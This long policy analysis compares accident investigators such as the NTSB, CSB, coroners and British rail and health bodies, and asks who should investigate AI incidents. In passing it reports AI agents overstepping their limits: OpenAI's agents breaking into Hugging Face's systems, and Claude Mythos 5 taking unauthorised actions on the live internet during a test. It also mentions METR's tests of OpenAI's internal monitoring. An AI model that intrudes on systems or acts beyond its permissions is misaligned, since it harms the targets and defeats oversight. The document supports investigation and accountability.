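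Developers have good reasons to keep some material on their premises. A competitor or a foreign government would pay a great deal for a leading model's weights or an account of how its developer trained it. Outside investigators are attractive targets too. According to METR, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026, and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either incident. A confidentiality agreement usually doesn't protect against a subpoena, so notes that leave a developer's office could also end up in court.

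On-site access solves much of this. Investigators work on the company's machines and take away their findings but not the data. But the company can see what they look at, and it controls their computing power and hours. Casar dismissed METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI as "supervised access". A public investigator would need the right to bring its own tools, run its own searches and stay until it had finished.

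Someone also has to decide what counts as a secret, and the NTSB does this itself. In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's safety testing of its gpt-oss models and wanted to mention differences between a published paper and an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had followed up on a recommendation. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI asked it to remove the reference because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR said its conclusions did not change. But a reference to a draft is much less sensitive than a model's weights, and removing it left readers knowing a little less about how OpenAI had responded to advice.

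### Cruise and the video nobody explained

A company can give an official the decisive evidence and still leave them with the wrong idea of what happened. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

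Cruise's staff met state and federal officials the next day. They described the first part of the accident and played a video, but did not mention the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had seen only footage that ended at the first stop, and heard about the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. On 24 October the department suspended the company's permits to run driverless cars.

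General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong with the disclosures. Its lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and Cruise published their report in January 2024. According to the report, staff had intended to play the video for officials instead of explaining what it showed, and poor internet connections had kept some officials from seeing it properly. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not show intent to deceive.

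In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an NHTSA investigation. Its written account of the crash had left out the dragging. Under a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine, on top of the $1.5 million it had already agreed to pay NHTSA.

The law firm's report was tougher on its client, Cruise, than a cynic would expect, perhaps because the company needed its permits back and a gentle report would not have helped. It also revealed details that regulators had lacked. However, its finding on intent, the question on which Cruise had the most to lose, fits poorly with what the company later admitted. Cruise could also have kept the whole report private, since a client normally decides whether to waive legal privilege.

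NHTSA had a standing order that required Cruise to report crashes, so omitting that its car had dragged a pedestrian was itself an offence. Investigators of AI incidents mostly lack such an order, so a developer that hands over a thousand transcripts without mentioning the one that matters might break no rule.

### A safe space for witnesses

American law gives limited protection to witnesses who speak frankly to a safety investigator. Courts cannot admit an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages, but they can admit the factual reports its investigators write. The agency also routinely publishes interview transcripts, so anyone, including lawyers, can read what an engineer told it.

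England protects health workers much more strongly. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work under that name in October 2023, looks into risks to patients and can require people to answer questions. Under the Health and Care Act 2022, it may not normally disclose what it gathers, even to an employer, a regulator or the police, a protection known as the safe space. The body can disclose material to deal with a serious and continuing danger to patients. Anyone else who wants material disclosed must persuade the High Court that justice requires it, and the judge has to weigh the risk that future witnesses will keep quiet. The body's reports are not normally admissible in proceedings that decide liability.

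The safe space does not cover the hospital's own files. Police can still obtain the original notes and equipment logs from the hospital, and patients can ask for their records. A similar rule for AI would protect what an engineer told the investigator about the decision to restart a test, but a court could still obtain the transcripts and alerts.

Critics say that this kind of secrecy fails the people who were hurt. Action against Medical Accidents, a British charity for injured patients, objected to the safe space while Parliament was considering it. A bereaved mother may find that a public official knows what the nurse on duty said but is not allowed to tell her. Organisations could also abuse the arrangement by making their worst admissions only to investigators, who have to keep them secret.

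Supporters reply that without protection, the nurse might have said nothing to anyone. They also point out that the investigator still publishes its findings, and that hospitals have a separate legal duty to tell patients when something has gone seriously wrong. This is persuasive up to a point, but it is hard to measure how much more people say when the law protects them, and the argument rests mostly on professional experience. It is also weaker when the victim has no other source of information. A patient can get medical records from a hospital, but the family of someone who died after talking to a chatbot may have no comparable right to the developer's internal alerts. The case for protecting statements is therefore much stronger if victims can obtain the records. England makes an exception for certain deaths and brain injuries of babies during birth. A separate programme investigates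 these without the safe space and gives its reports to the families.

Witnesses also need to believe that the protection will last. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. Even if the commission kept the investigators strictly separate from its other staff, a nurse might hesitate to confide in someone whose colleagues could take the hospital to court.

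### When the police are investigating too

A criminal inquiry makes all this harder. In the United States, the NTSB normally has priority at the scene of a transport accident. But if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that an intentional crime may have caused the accident, the FBI takes the lead. A rule like this could be hard to apply to a break-in by an AI. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI about an apparent crime before anyone knew that the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

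Engineers who fear prosecution can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, and their lawyers will usually advise them to. A company has no such right under American law and must hand over its records. Investigators may therefore have the logs for a year or more before anyone will explain them.

A British tram accident shows how the two inquiries can run side by side. In November 2016 a tram took a bend too fast at Sandilands in Croydon, south London, and overturned, killing seven people. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which does not assign blame, and the British Transport Police both investigated. By law, the branch cannot give its witness statements to the police unless a court orders it to, though the two can share physical and technical evidence. The branch published its report after 13 months. The court cases took much longer. The driver was acquitted in June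 2023, and the next month a judge fined the operator and Transport for London a total of £14 million. If the safety investigators had waited for the courts to finish, passengers would not have had an official account of the causes for more than six years.

When two teams investigate the same crash, they often quarrel over who may take the vehicle apart first. The digital evidence from an AI incident should cause less trouble, since each team can have a copy of the logs and the model. The teams would still compete for the few engineers who understand that evidence.

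### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had also been METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

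OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or link the decision to METR. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) offers a possible explanation, reporting that the company suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks, since the police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched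 on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the outside team.

The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and gave this reason only verbally. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang was told that the problem was opening an executive's email, but says that the company had granted that access for recruiting and that IT staff had not acted on a request to remove it.

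Outsiders cannot tell who is right. If messages did disappear, they might have supported either side. An investigator who uses disappearing messages with staff also loses a record that could later protect a source. OpenAI is entitled to punish real leaks of model designs. But its other staff have seen Korbak, METR's main contact, lose a job about five weeks after METR's report came out, with no public explanation of which rule Korbak broke. An engineer asked to help the next outside team may reasonably decide to say as little as possible.

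In their letter, the three also worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access. There was no clear sign of this by 22 October, when METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which a METR employee and a Redwood employee had carried out together. But some or all of that work may have taken place before the dismissals.

The law gives such employees limited protection. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate it. That list does not include invited evaluators such as METR. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's allegedly restrictive secrecy agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers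 urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. Such a promise would be welcome, but OpenAI would still decide which conversations it covered. If a public investigator orders an engineer to attend an interview, the engineer can at least tell the company that attendance was compulsory.

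## Which recommendations were carried out, and why

Even with full access to records and witnesses, coroners, the CSB and the NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow their recommendations, so much of their value depends on what firms and governments choose to do. The CSB reports that it has closed 88% of its recommendations. This and other encouraging figures may not show how many recommendations were carried out, because the agencies count in different ways and some of their totals include promises or even refusals.

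### A reply, an agreement, a closed file and a change

All five recipients replied to the coroner's report on Molly Russell's death, but Meta gave no dates for anything it proposed.

Agreement to act on a recommendation is worth more than a reply, but the recommendation can still remain open for years. In March 2003, after a fire at a petroleum products plant in Texas, the CSB asked the International Code Council to tighten its model fire code for plants that are not staffed around the clock. CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* still listed the request as open in autumn 2026, with the status "acceptable response", which means that the council has a satisfactory plan.

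The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) can close the file on a recommendation even if the recipient has changed nothing. It closes a file when the recipient has finished the work, but also when the plant no longer exists or when the board accepts the recipient's reasons for refusing. It can also close a file as "unacceptable" if the recipient has refused or has not answered within 270 days. A recommendation is adopted when the recipient has completed the recommended change or an equivalent one, and this is the hardest of these outcomes to measure.

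### What recipients told researchers in Victoria

In *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked organisations what they had done about recommendations from coroners in Victoria, Australia. The survey covered recommendations received between November 2009 and July 2012, just after the state began requiring written answers. The researchers waited at least six months after each coroner's findings and sought the most senior person who knew what the organisation had done. Of 153 organisations, 90 took part, and these had received 164 recommendations.

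The organisations said they had accepted and implemented 60 of the 164 recommendations (37%) and rejected 45 (27%). In the other 59 cases (36%), they had taken the recommended action, but not because of the coroner's recommendation. The action was therefore complete or under way for 73% of the recommendations, but only about half of it was prompted by the coroner.

Organisations could give several reasons for acting without the coroner's advice. They cited their own investigation in 28 of the 59 cases, the death itself in 24 and the coroner's investigation in 12. They said they had anticipated the recommendation in only six. They had plenty of time to act first, because coroners took nearly three years on average to make recommendations after a death.

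The 37% includes nine of the 60 accepted cases in which the organisation was still considering what form its action would take. Without those nine, the figure falls to 51 completed changes, or 31%. Nobody checked the answers, and Sutherland and colleagues treat their own figure as an upper limit. If the 63 organisations that did not take part had received as many recommendations each as those that did, and carried out none, the share would drop to about 18%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on which organisations answered.

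The survey is also a poor guide to how an AI developer would behave. Only five of the 90 respondents were private companies, while more than half were government departments, regulators or other statutory bodies. Most of the accepted changes involved training or written policies. Only five of the 60 modified equipment or a product, as a developer would have to do if a coroner asked it to change how a chatbot answers teenagers.

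### What remains of the Chemical Safety Board's 88%

In May 2026, 116 of the CSB's 1,035 recommendations were open, as Coyle (2026) reported in *CSB Updated the Status of 6 Investigation Recommendations*. By the autumn, the CSB listed 129 open out of 1,061. It had closed 13 more, but the number of open recommendations rose because its new reports added 26. If the board stopped investigating, its closure rate would rise towards 100%.

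CSB's *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) describes all 902 recommendations closed by September 2025 as "successfully closed", including those that recipients refused. By the summer of 2025, the board had closed 48 recommendations as unacceptable or unanswered, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump administration tries to slash funding for chemical disaster oversight*. The article says that recipients had adopted 843, but that figure is the total minus the open and unacceptable recommendations, so it probably also includes some that had lapsed or that the board had withdrawn.

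The most recent full breakdown among these figures, CSB's *Recommendations Statistics* from January 2017, shows 53 recommendations closed because they no longer applied or because the board had reconsidered or replaced them. Subtracting these 53 from the newest total gives a rough upper limit on the number adopted.

| | Recommendations | Share of all issued |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by autumn 2026 | 1,061 | 100% |
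| Closed | 932 | 88% |
| After removing 48 unacceptable or unanswered (2025 count) | 884 | 83% |
| After also removing 53 lapsed, reconsidered or replaced (2017 count) | 831 | 78% |

The real figure is probably lower, since both groups are likely to have grown since those counts. CSB's *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022) covers 156 files the board closed between October 2014 and September 2019, and classes 45 of them (29%) as unimplemented. If the files closed since January 2017 had the same failure rate, recipients would have carried out about 760 recommendations in all, or 72%. An adoption rate between 70% and 80% is still good for a board that cannot punish anyone.

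*U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Track Adherence*, a 2007 report by the EPA Office of Inspector General, found that the board did not follow up on closed recommendations to see whether the changes lasted. The board now surveys a sample every five years. For the 2020 follow-up, it asked nine recipients about 22 recommendations. It limited the survey to nine because federal paperwork rules require approval for surveys of ten or more. Chevron declined to answer questions about four. The other recipients said that 15 of the remaining 18 were still in effect.

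The CSB reports this as 83%, which leaves out Chevron's four because their status is unknown. As a share of all 22, it is 68%. At least one of the lapses was harmless, since the plant had closed. But the board relied on what recipients wrote on a form, so it had no independent confirmation that an alarm still worked or that managers still held the audits they had promised.

### How the NTSB counts acceptance

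The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* shows an acceptance rate of 80.5% in 1988 and 82.2% in 2008, with little change in between. The rate is so steady that it is probably cumulative, in which case even a very bad year would barely affect it.

The rate also counts plans. Counts for individual federal agencies from the later 2000s reproduce the published percentages exactly with this formula:

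acceptance rate = (completed + acceptable plans) ÷ (completed + acceptable plans + refused + unacceptable replies)

The formula leaves out recommendations that still await an answer and those the NTSB has withdrawn or replaced. For the pipeline regulator, the formula gave (12 + 23) ÷ (12 + 23 + 0 + 3), or 92%. The regulator had completed 12 of the 41 recommendations addressed to it.

| Recipient | Acceptance rate | Completed, out of all issued | Share completed |
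|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | 92% | 12 of 41 | 29% |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 89% | 209 of 335 | 62% |
| Federal Highway Administration | 89% | 356 of 477 | 75% |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 76% | 314 of 548 | 57% |
| Coast Guard | 73% | 793 of 1,237 | 64% |

Of the five agencies, the pipeline regulator had the highest acceptance rate but had completed the smallest share of its recommendations. However, it was created only in 2005 and had had little time to finish the 25 open recommendations it took over from its predecessor. The Coast Guard had the lowest acceptance rate but had completed more than twice as large a share as the pipeline regulator.

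The numbers for each type of transport are too small to show much. Of the recommendations the NTSB closed in 2012, it judged the outcome acceptable for 26 of 32 in rail, 15 of 22 on roads, six of seven at sea and five of six for pipelines. If one of those five pipeline recommendations had been refused, the acceptable share would have fallen from 83% to 67%.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 131 recommendations issued in 2025, as well as 67 closed as acceptable and nine closed as unacceptable. Dividing 67 by 131 doesn't give a meaningful acceptance rate, because the agency counts a new recommendation once even if it goes to several recipients, but counts each recipient separately when it closes the file. Most of the closed files also date from earlier years, because recipients usually take several years to finish. Of the 76 closures with a verdict, 88% were acceptable, but that figure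 leaves out every recipient still delaying.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The share of an investigator's recommendations that are carried out can depend heavily on how hard they are to carry out. Suppose recipients carry out 90% of easy recommendations and 30% of hard ones, whoever makes them. An investigator that makes 80 easy recommendations and 20 hard ones gets 72 + 6 = 78 changes, a rate of 78%. One that makes 20 easy and 80 hard gets 18 + 24 = 42, a rate of 42%. The second looks much less effective, although both are equally persuasive and the second has obtained four times as many hard changes. If it dropped all its hard recommendations, its rate would rise to 90%, but it would obtain only 18 changes.

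Asking for less tends to raise the share of an agency's recommendations that are adopted, and an agency that has to defend its budget every year might be tempted to do it. PEER, a group that supports public employees who raise environmental concerns, alleged something similar about the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). PEER's *Decline in Number and Scope of CSB Report Recommendations* (2018) compares the board's investigations under two chairs and describes a decline under the second. The comparison is weak evidence of timidity, because the two chairs dealt with different accidents. But a high adoption rate would not rule out timidity, since the board could have achieved it by asking for less.

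Some recommendations are easy to adopt because they only ask the recipient to encourage somebody else. After a ship's anchor damaged an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB asked the pipeline regulator for a bulletin promoting safety management systems to pipeline operators. The regulator issued it in March 2025. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* correctly lists the recommendation as adopted, but the bulletin does not require any operator to set up such a system.

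The rates also leave out changes that firms make before anyone issues a recommendation. The NTSB counted 356 such "safety actions" in 2025, up 84% on the year before. In one case, investigators could not tell why a Boston streetcar driver had run through a double red signal, because the car had no cameras. They explained the value of recorders to the transit authority, which began installing them on all its streetcars in April 2025. After a train hit the buffer at a station near Philadelphia, the operator cut the speed limit on the approach to end-of-line stations from 15 mph to 5 mph. An agency that persuades firms early may have mostly disputed recommendations left for its final report, which would lower its adoption rate.

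Differences in counting can be just as misleading. A 2006 review in Queensland found that public agencies had fully or partly implemented 68% of coroners' recommendations, including cases where they acted before the coroner gave any advice. Victoria's figure is 73% if such cases are included and 37% if they are not. In air safety, InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* grouped recommendations that the aviation regulator had refused with ones that the NTSB had replaced, which produces a higher failure rate than counting refusals alone.

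### Duties to reply

Legislators often propose a duty to respond to recommendations as a compromise between voluntary advice and binding orders. Existing duties differ in who must respond and in whether anyone judges the result.

| Investigator | Who must answer | Deadline | Who judges whether the work is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coroners in England and Wales | Every recipient of a prevention report | 56 days | Nobody |
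| Coroners in Victoria | Public authorities and entities, but not ministers | Three months | Nobody, though the court publishes the replies |
| Coroners in New Zealand | Nobody | None | Nobody |
| CSB | The EPA and the labor secretary | 180 days | The board, by vote |
| NTSB | The transportation department | 90 days | The NTSB |
| Rail Accident Investigation Branch (Britain) | The regulator, on behalf of the firms | 12 months | The regulator, with comments from the branch |

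There is little evidence that these duties to reply lead organisations to adopt more recommendations. In Victoria, organisations rated the mandatory, published reply as important in 31 of the 60 cases where they accepted a recommendation. They cited their reputation in 37 cases and preventing death or injury in 56. They may well have overstated their concern for safety, so the duty to reply could have mattered more than they reported.

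Before Victoria introduced the duty, a 2008 study found that organisations there accepted or partly accepted 39% of recommendations, almost the same as the later 37%. However, Sutherland and colleagues point out that the earlier researchers could not classify a third of the responses and did not explain how they judged the rest. The duty might therefore have had an effect that comparing the two figures would not reveal.

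Among the recommendation files the NTSB closed in 2012, the US transportation department and the Coast Guard had acted acceptably on 78 of 133, or 59%. Subtracting these from the year's totals leaves 43 of 48, or 90%, for companies, states and everyone else, most of whom had no duty to reply. The federal agencies probably did worse because they receive the hardest requests, such as writing a rule for an entire industry, not because they had a duty to reply. The NTSB can also leave a silent company's file open for years, as it did with Tesla, and these figures do not count an open file as a failure.

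Congress has added some pressure on federal agencies that receive recommendations. *Title 49 Transportation* of the U.S. Code requires the NTSB to send Congress an annual list of the recommendations it closed as unacceptable among those made to the transportation secretary and the Coast Guard, with any explanation it received. A member of Congress can then ask an official to defend a particular refusal. No similar list covers companies, although a company's refusal can matter just as much when only a few firms build the product.

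A duty to reply is still worth having, because replying costs little and puts the organisation's reasons in writing. Nearly four-fifths of the Victorian organisations put the cost of preparing their response below A$20,000. But a well-written reply can make inaction look respectable if nobody compares it with what the organisation later does.

### What makes a request easier to carry out

Research on coroners' recommendations links adoption to clear wording, good evidence, affordable measures and a single recipient able to act. It also suggests that recommendations are adopted more often when the coroner points out earlier, similar deaths and when the press takes an interest. Adoption appears less likely when a recommendation needs new legislation, implies blame or arrives long after the death. These patterns are plausible, but each is supported by at most five publications, and some of the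 features, such as an affordable measure for one organisation, would make a request easier to meet however well the investigator wrote it.

Vague wording may also matter less than critics assume. The Victorian organisations said they understood what the coroner wanted in 93% of cases. When they rejected a recommendation, they more often called it impractical (18 of 45) or irrelevant to their work (16) than unclear (3). Coroners could have learned of some of these objections beforehand, but only 53 of the 90 organisations said they had been given a chance to provide the coroner with information.

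Two recent CSB recommendations had nearly every feature of an easy request. In November 2024 a reactor ruptured at the Givaudan food-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, after a sugar ingredient overheated and decomposed. In its final report, published on 27 May 2026, the board asked the supplier, International Molasses, to add the decomposition temperature and the dangers of decomposition to its safety data sheets. It also asked the Corn Refiners Association to alert its members and request that they do the same. By the autumn the board had closed both recommendations as carried out. The supplier only had to revise documents, and the association only had to send a message, whether or not its members acted on it.

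The CSB's requests after a 2006 explosion at an ink and paint factory in Danvers, Massachusetts, took much longer. The board wanted better fire rules for buildings where companies heat flammable liquids. Massachusetts took more than six years to adopt a revised fire code incorporating the board's recommendations, which it did on 1 January 2015, according to ISHN. The International Code Council's file from the same accident was still open in autumn 2026, 18 years after the board's report. A state that has had an explosion has a stronger reason to act than a body whose code serves many states.

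### Combustible dust

Fine particles of sugar, flour, wood or metal suspended in the air can explode if a spark ignites them. In 2006 the CSB published a study of 281 dust fires and explosions that killed 119 workers in American industry between 1980 and 2005. It recommended that OSHA write a general standard requiring employers to control the hazard. The recommendation was clear, addressed to the responsible agency and supported by years of evidence, and OSHA had regulated dust in grain facilities since 1987.

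Two years later, dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. OSHA increased its inspections and began work on a standard in 2009, but did not finish it. In July 2013 the CSB voted unanimously to classify OSHA's response as unacceptable and made combustible dust the first item on its "most wanted" list, as Morrison reported in *Recap*. At the same meeting, the board also acknowledged the progress OSHA had made and the obstacles it faced, according to The Pump Handle's *Preventable deaths and unacceptable progress* (2013).

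OSHA has to show that a rule addresses a significant risk and that employers can afford to comply, and it often has to defend the rule in court. Combustible dust is especially hard to regulate because it occurs in so many industries, from bakeries to metal recycling. But these difficulties do not fully explain the long delay in issuing a combustible dust standard. OSHA removed the standard from its agenda in 2017, and the CSB still lists combustible dust among its advocacy priorities.

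Without a general rule, protection depends heavily on the individual company. A dust explosion at Didion Milling's corn mill in Wisconsin killed five workers in 2017. Didion has since hired outside specialists to assess its dust hazards and its systems for detecting and suppressing explosions, as the CSB recommended, and the CSB has closed those recommendations as carried out. A dust explosion at AL Solutions, a metal recycler in West Virginia, killed three workers in 2010. In October 2020 the CSB closed four recommendations to that company, judging that it had responded unacceptably or not at all. Both companies had lost workers and received detailed advice from the CSB, so deaths and a good investigation were not enough to guarantee that a company would act.

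### Fifty years of asking for train control

The NTSB waited even longer for positive train control, a system that brakes a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. It began pressing for such protection after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. Over the following decades it investigated more than a hundred accidents that the system could have prevented, and from 1990 it kept it on its list of most wanted improvements.

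Railroads objected to the cost, with some justification. When the Federal Railroad Administration later wrote the rule, it estimated the costs at about 20 times the safety benefits. Automatic braking also fails to prevent many common kinds of rail accident, such as collisions with cars at level crossings. A recipient can therefore refuse a recommendation for reasons that deserve an answer, but such a refusal lowers the adoption rate just as much as neglect does.

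On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Within weeks Congress passed a law requiring train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain dangerous chemicals. President George W. Bush signed it on 16 October. This one accident made legislators willing to impose the cost, and the NTSB had a detailed proposal ready, though its evidence had not suddenly improved.

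Even with the law, the change came late. In May 2015 a passenger train entered a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. The system was not yet working on that stretch of track. Congress extended the deadline that autumn, and the railroads finished at the end of 2020. For most of those 50 years, a tracker could have listed studies, trials and agreements in principle while most of the network had no working system.

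Britain reached a different compromise. After a collision at Clapham Junction killed 35 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended automatic train protection throughout the rail network. The government later rejected this as too expensive for the number of lives it would save, and required a simpler, cheaper system. The railway had installed that system by the end of 2003, but by then a collision at Ladbroke Grove had killed 31 people. An investigator and a finance ministry could disagree in good faith about whether the cheaper system was equivalent, and therefore about whether the recommendation was adopted.

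### British rail: a regulator has to report back

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which investigated the Sandilands tram crash, cannot enforce its recommendations. It sends most of them to the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, and names the company that should act. The regulator must ensure that the company considers each recommendation and acts on it where appropriate. Within a year, the regulator must tell the branch what the company has done, or why it has done nothing. The regulator publishes its report on each recommendation.

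In this follow-up, somebody other than the company judges what the company promises to do. The regulator also has inspectors who know the company, and it can issue a legal notice if the company fails to take reasonably practicable safety measures. The regulator cannot enforce a recommendation just because the branch made it. But a company that refuses one has to explain itself to a body that might compel it to act anyway, which puts it under more pressure than a coroner's letter would.

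After Sandilands, the branch made 15 recommendations. The tram industry set up a national safety and standards body, and the Croydon network installed a system that brakes a tram automatically if it approaches certain bends too fast. The operators made these substantial changes while the criminal inquiry was still going on. Seven deaths and the prospect of prosecution would also have pushed them to make changes, so the reporting system cannot be given all the credit.

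The arrangement is weak when the regulator is part of the problem. One of the Sandilands recommendations, for example, asked the regulator to review how it supervised tramways. A regulator can also be too easily satisfied by a company it deals with every week. The branch partly guards against this by stating publicly when it has concerns about the response to a recommendation. The CSB did the same with OSHA over dust, but it had no third body to turn to when OSHA still did not act.

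### What the evidence cannot show about independence

None of these figures isolates the effect of an investigator's independence, or of the firm's participation, on whether recommendations are adopted. Sutherland and colleagues studied only coroners, so they could not compare them with less independent investigators. The CSB and the NTSB give firms different roles, but they also deal with different industries, make different requests and count the results differently, so any of these differences could explain a gap between their rates.

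The Victorian survey suggests that organisations act on their own findings, sometimes before a coroner recommends anything. This is one reason to let firms investigate themselves quickly. But the survey cannot show what the organisations would have done without a coroner's involvement, and it includes only measures that a coroner later thought worth recommending. It would not count problems that an organisation missed or preferred not to examine.

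The effect of participation is similarly unclear. Of the 53 organisations that had a chance to inform the coroner, 40 thought the coroner had taken their views into account. The survey does not report whether those 40 carried out more of the recommendations. Even if they did, the reason could be that consultation made the advice more practical or that it made the advice milder.

Individual cases are no easier to interpret. BP faced investigations by the CSB and the Baker panel, fines from OSHA, and lawsuits at the same time, so nobody can say which of them produced a particular repair. Most of what the public knows about Microsoft's response to the cyber board comes from Microsoft, and OpenAI's outside inquiry left no recommendations whose adoption could be measured.

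A useful study would compare similar incidents examined by different kinds of investigator. Researchers would have to grade the difficulty of each recommendation before they knew whether it had been carried out, and inspectors rather than recipients would have to confirm the changes. Researchers would also need to compare what the investigators recommended, because a company could carry out everything its own inquiry proposed and still fail to address the larger causes, as BP might have done if it had relied only on its own report on Texas City.

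## Who should lead, and what the developer may do at each stage

The choice of who should investigate AI incidents has to rest on what each kind of body can do and how it tends to fail, because adoption rates do not show which kind should investigate. The five realistic candidates are a new public board, a branch of an existing agency, private evaluators working under public authority, a regulator, and the developer itself with outside review.

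### Five candidates to lead

Proposals for a new board predate the incidents of 2026. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2024) proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. They also wanted the law to make developers build systems that investigators could examine after an incident, perhaps with a counterpart to a flight recorder that captures a snapshot of the model's technical data. Arnold and Llerena made a similar case after the attack on Hugging Face. In passages quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they add that the new body should be able to bring in outside experts such as METR, and that the law could protect some confidential information.

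Such a board could compel evidence, but it would have no fines to impose and no rules of its own to defend. Its main weakness is the time it takes to create. The CSB waited eight years for its first budget. Dixon and Frase warned in March 2024 that the chance to set up a reporting system while the stakes were low was "rapidly closing". More than two and a half years later, Congress was still considering bills. A new board would also have to compete with AI companies for the few people who understand these systems.

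An existing agency could start sooner, because it already has staff, lawyers and a budget. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes such a plan for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, proposed by Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme. Officials, developers and industry experts would investigate together, and companies in the office's regulatory programme would pledge to publish the findings. The pledge is clever because a company signs it before it knows whether the findings will embarrass it. But the regulatory programme exists to exempt companies from some rules if their tools may benefit the state, so officials would be investigating products they had chosen to exempt.

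The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have a similar conflict, because it might have to explain why its own tests had missed a danger. A public tester can also be involved in the incident itself. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic said the test had deliberately allowed internet access. The institute's evidence would be essential to an inquiry into that incident, but the institute should not lead the inquiry.

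Private evaluators already have much of the expertise. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study by METR of the risks from agents used inside the companies, so four rivals were willing to admit the same outsiders. A public authority could accredit such groups, assign one to each incident and obtain the evidence for it. But there are few such groups, and they need the companies' goodwill between incidents. A ban on investigators who had worked with the developer in the past year would have kept METR out of any inquiry into those four companies. A more practical rule would have the authority choose and pay the evaluators, publish their recent dealings with the developer, and put at least one person without such dealings on each team.

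A regulator can order a repair as soon as it finds a fault, and Tesla's recall suggests how much that power matters. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition asks for binding government standards, which somebody has to enforce. But an engineer who admits a mistake to a regulator may be giving it evidence for an enforcement case, and a regulator is badly placed to judge its own rules. The regulator should receive the facts early and act on them, while somebody else conducts the interviews.

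The developer can start work within the hour. Anthropic published its first account nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and encouraged other labs to do similar reviews. But outsiders in a developer-led inquiry depend on the developer's consent. The developer may also describe internal supervision as external. OpenAI's review had external advisers, but the company's own committee oversaw it.

A permanent public investigator should lead the serious cases, with evaluators supplying much of the expertise under contract. Congress could create a board for AI or give the NTSB a new branch. That choice matters less than whether the investigator can compel evidence and has no duty to enforce rules or promote the industry. Until such an investigator exists, developers will mostly lead. The best available improvement is for a public body to publish terms for an inquiry that the company pays for, as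 the CSB did with BP. A company could refuse, but it would have to do so publicly.

### Reporting the incident and keeping the evidence

Whoever leads, the developer has to report what it knows. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, Fortune (2026) reported. Three days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. Often only the developer can connect an incident to its agents, but this can take a long time. If the reporting deadline starts only when the developer is certain, the report can come late.

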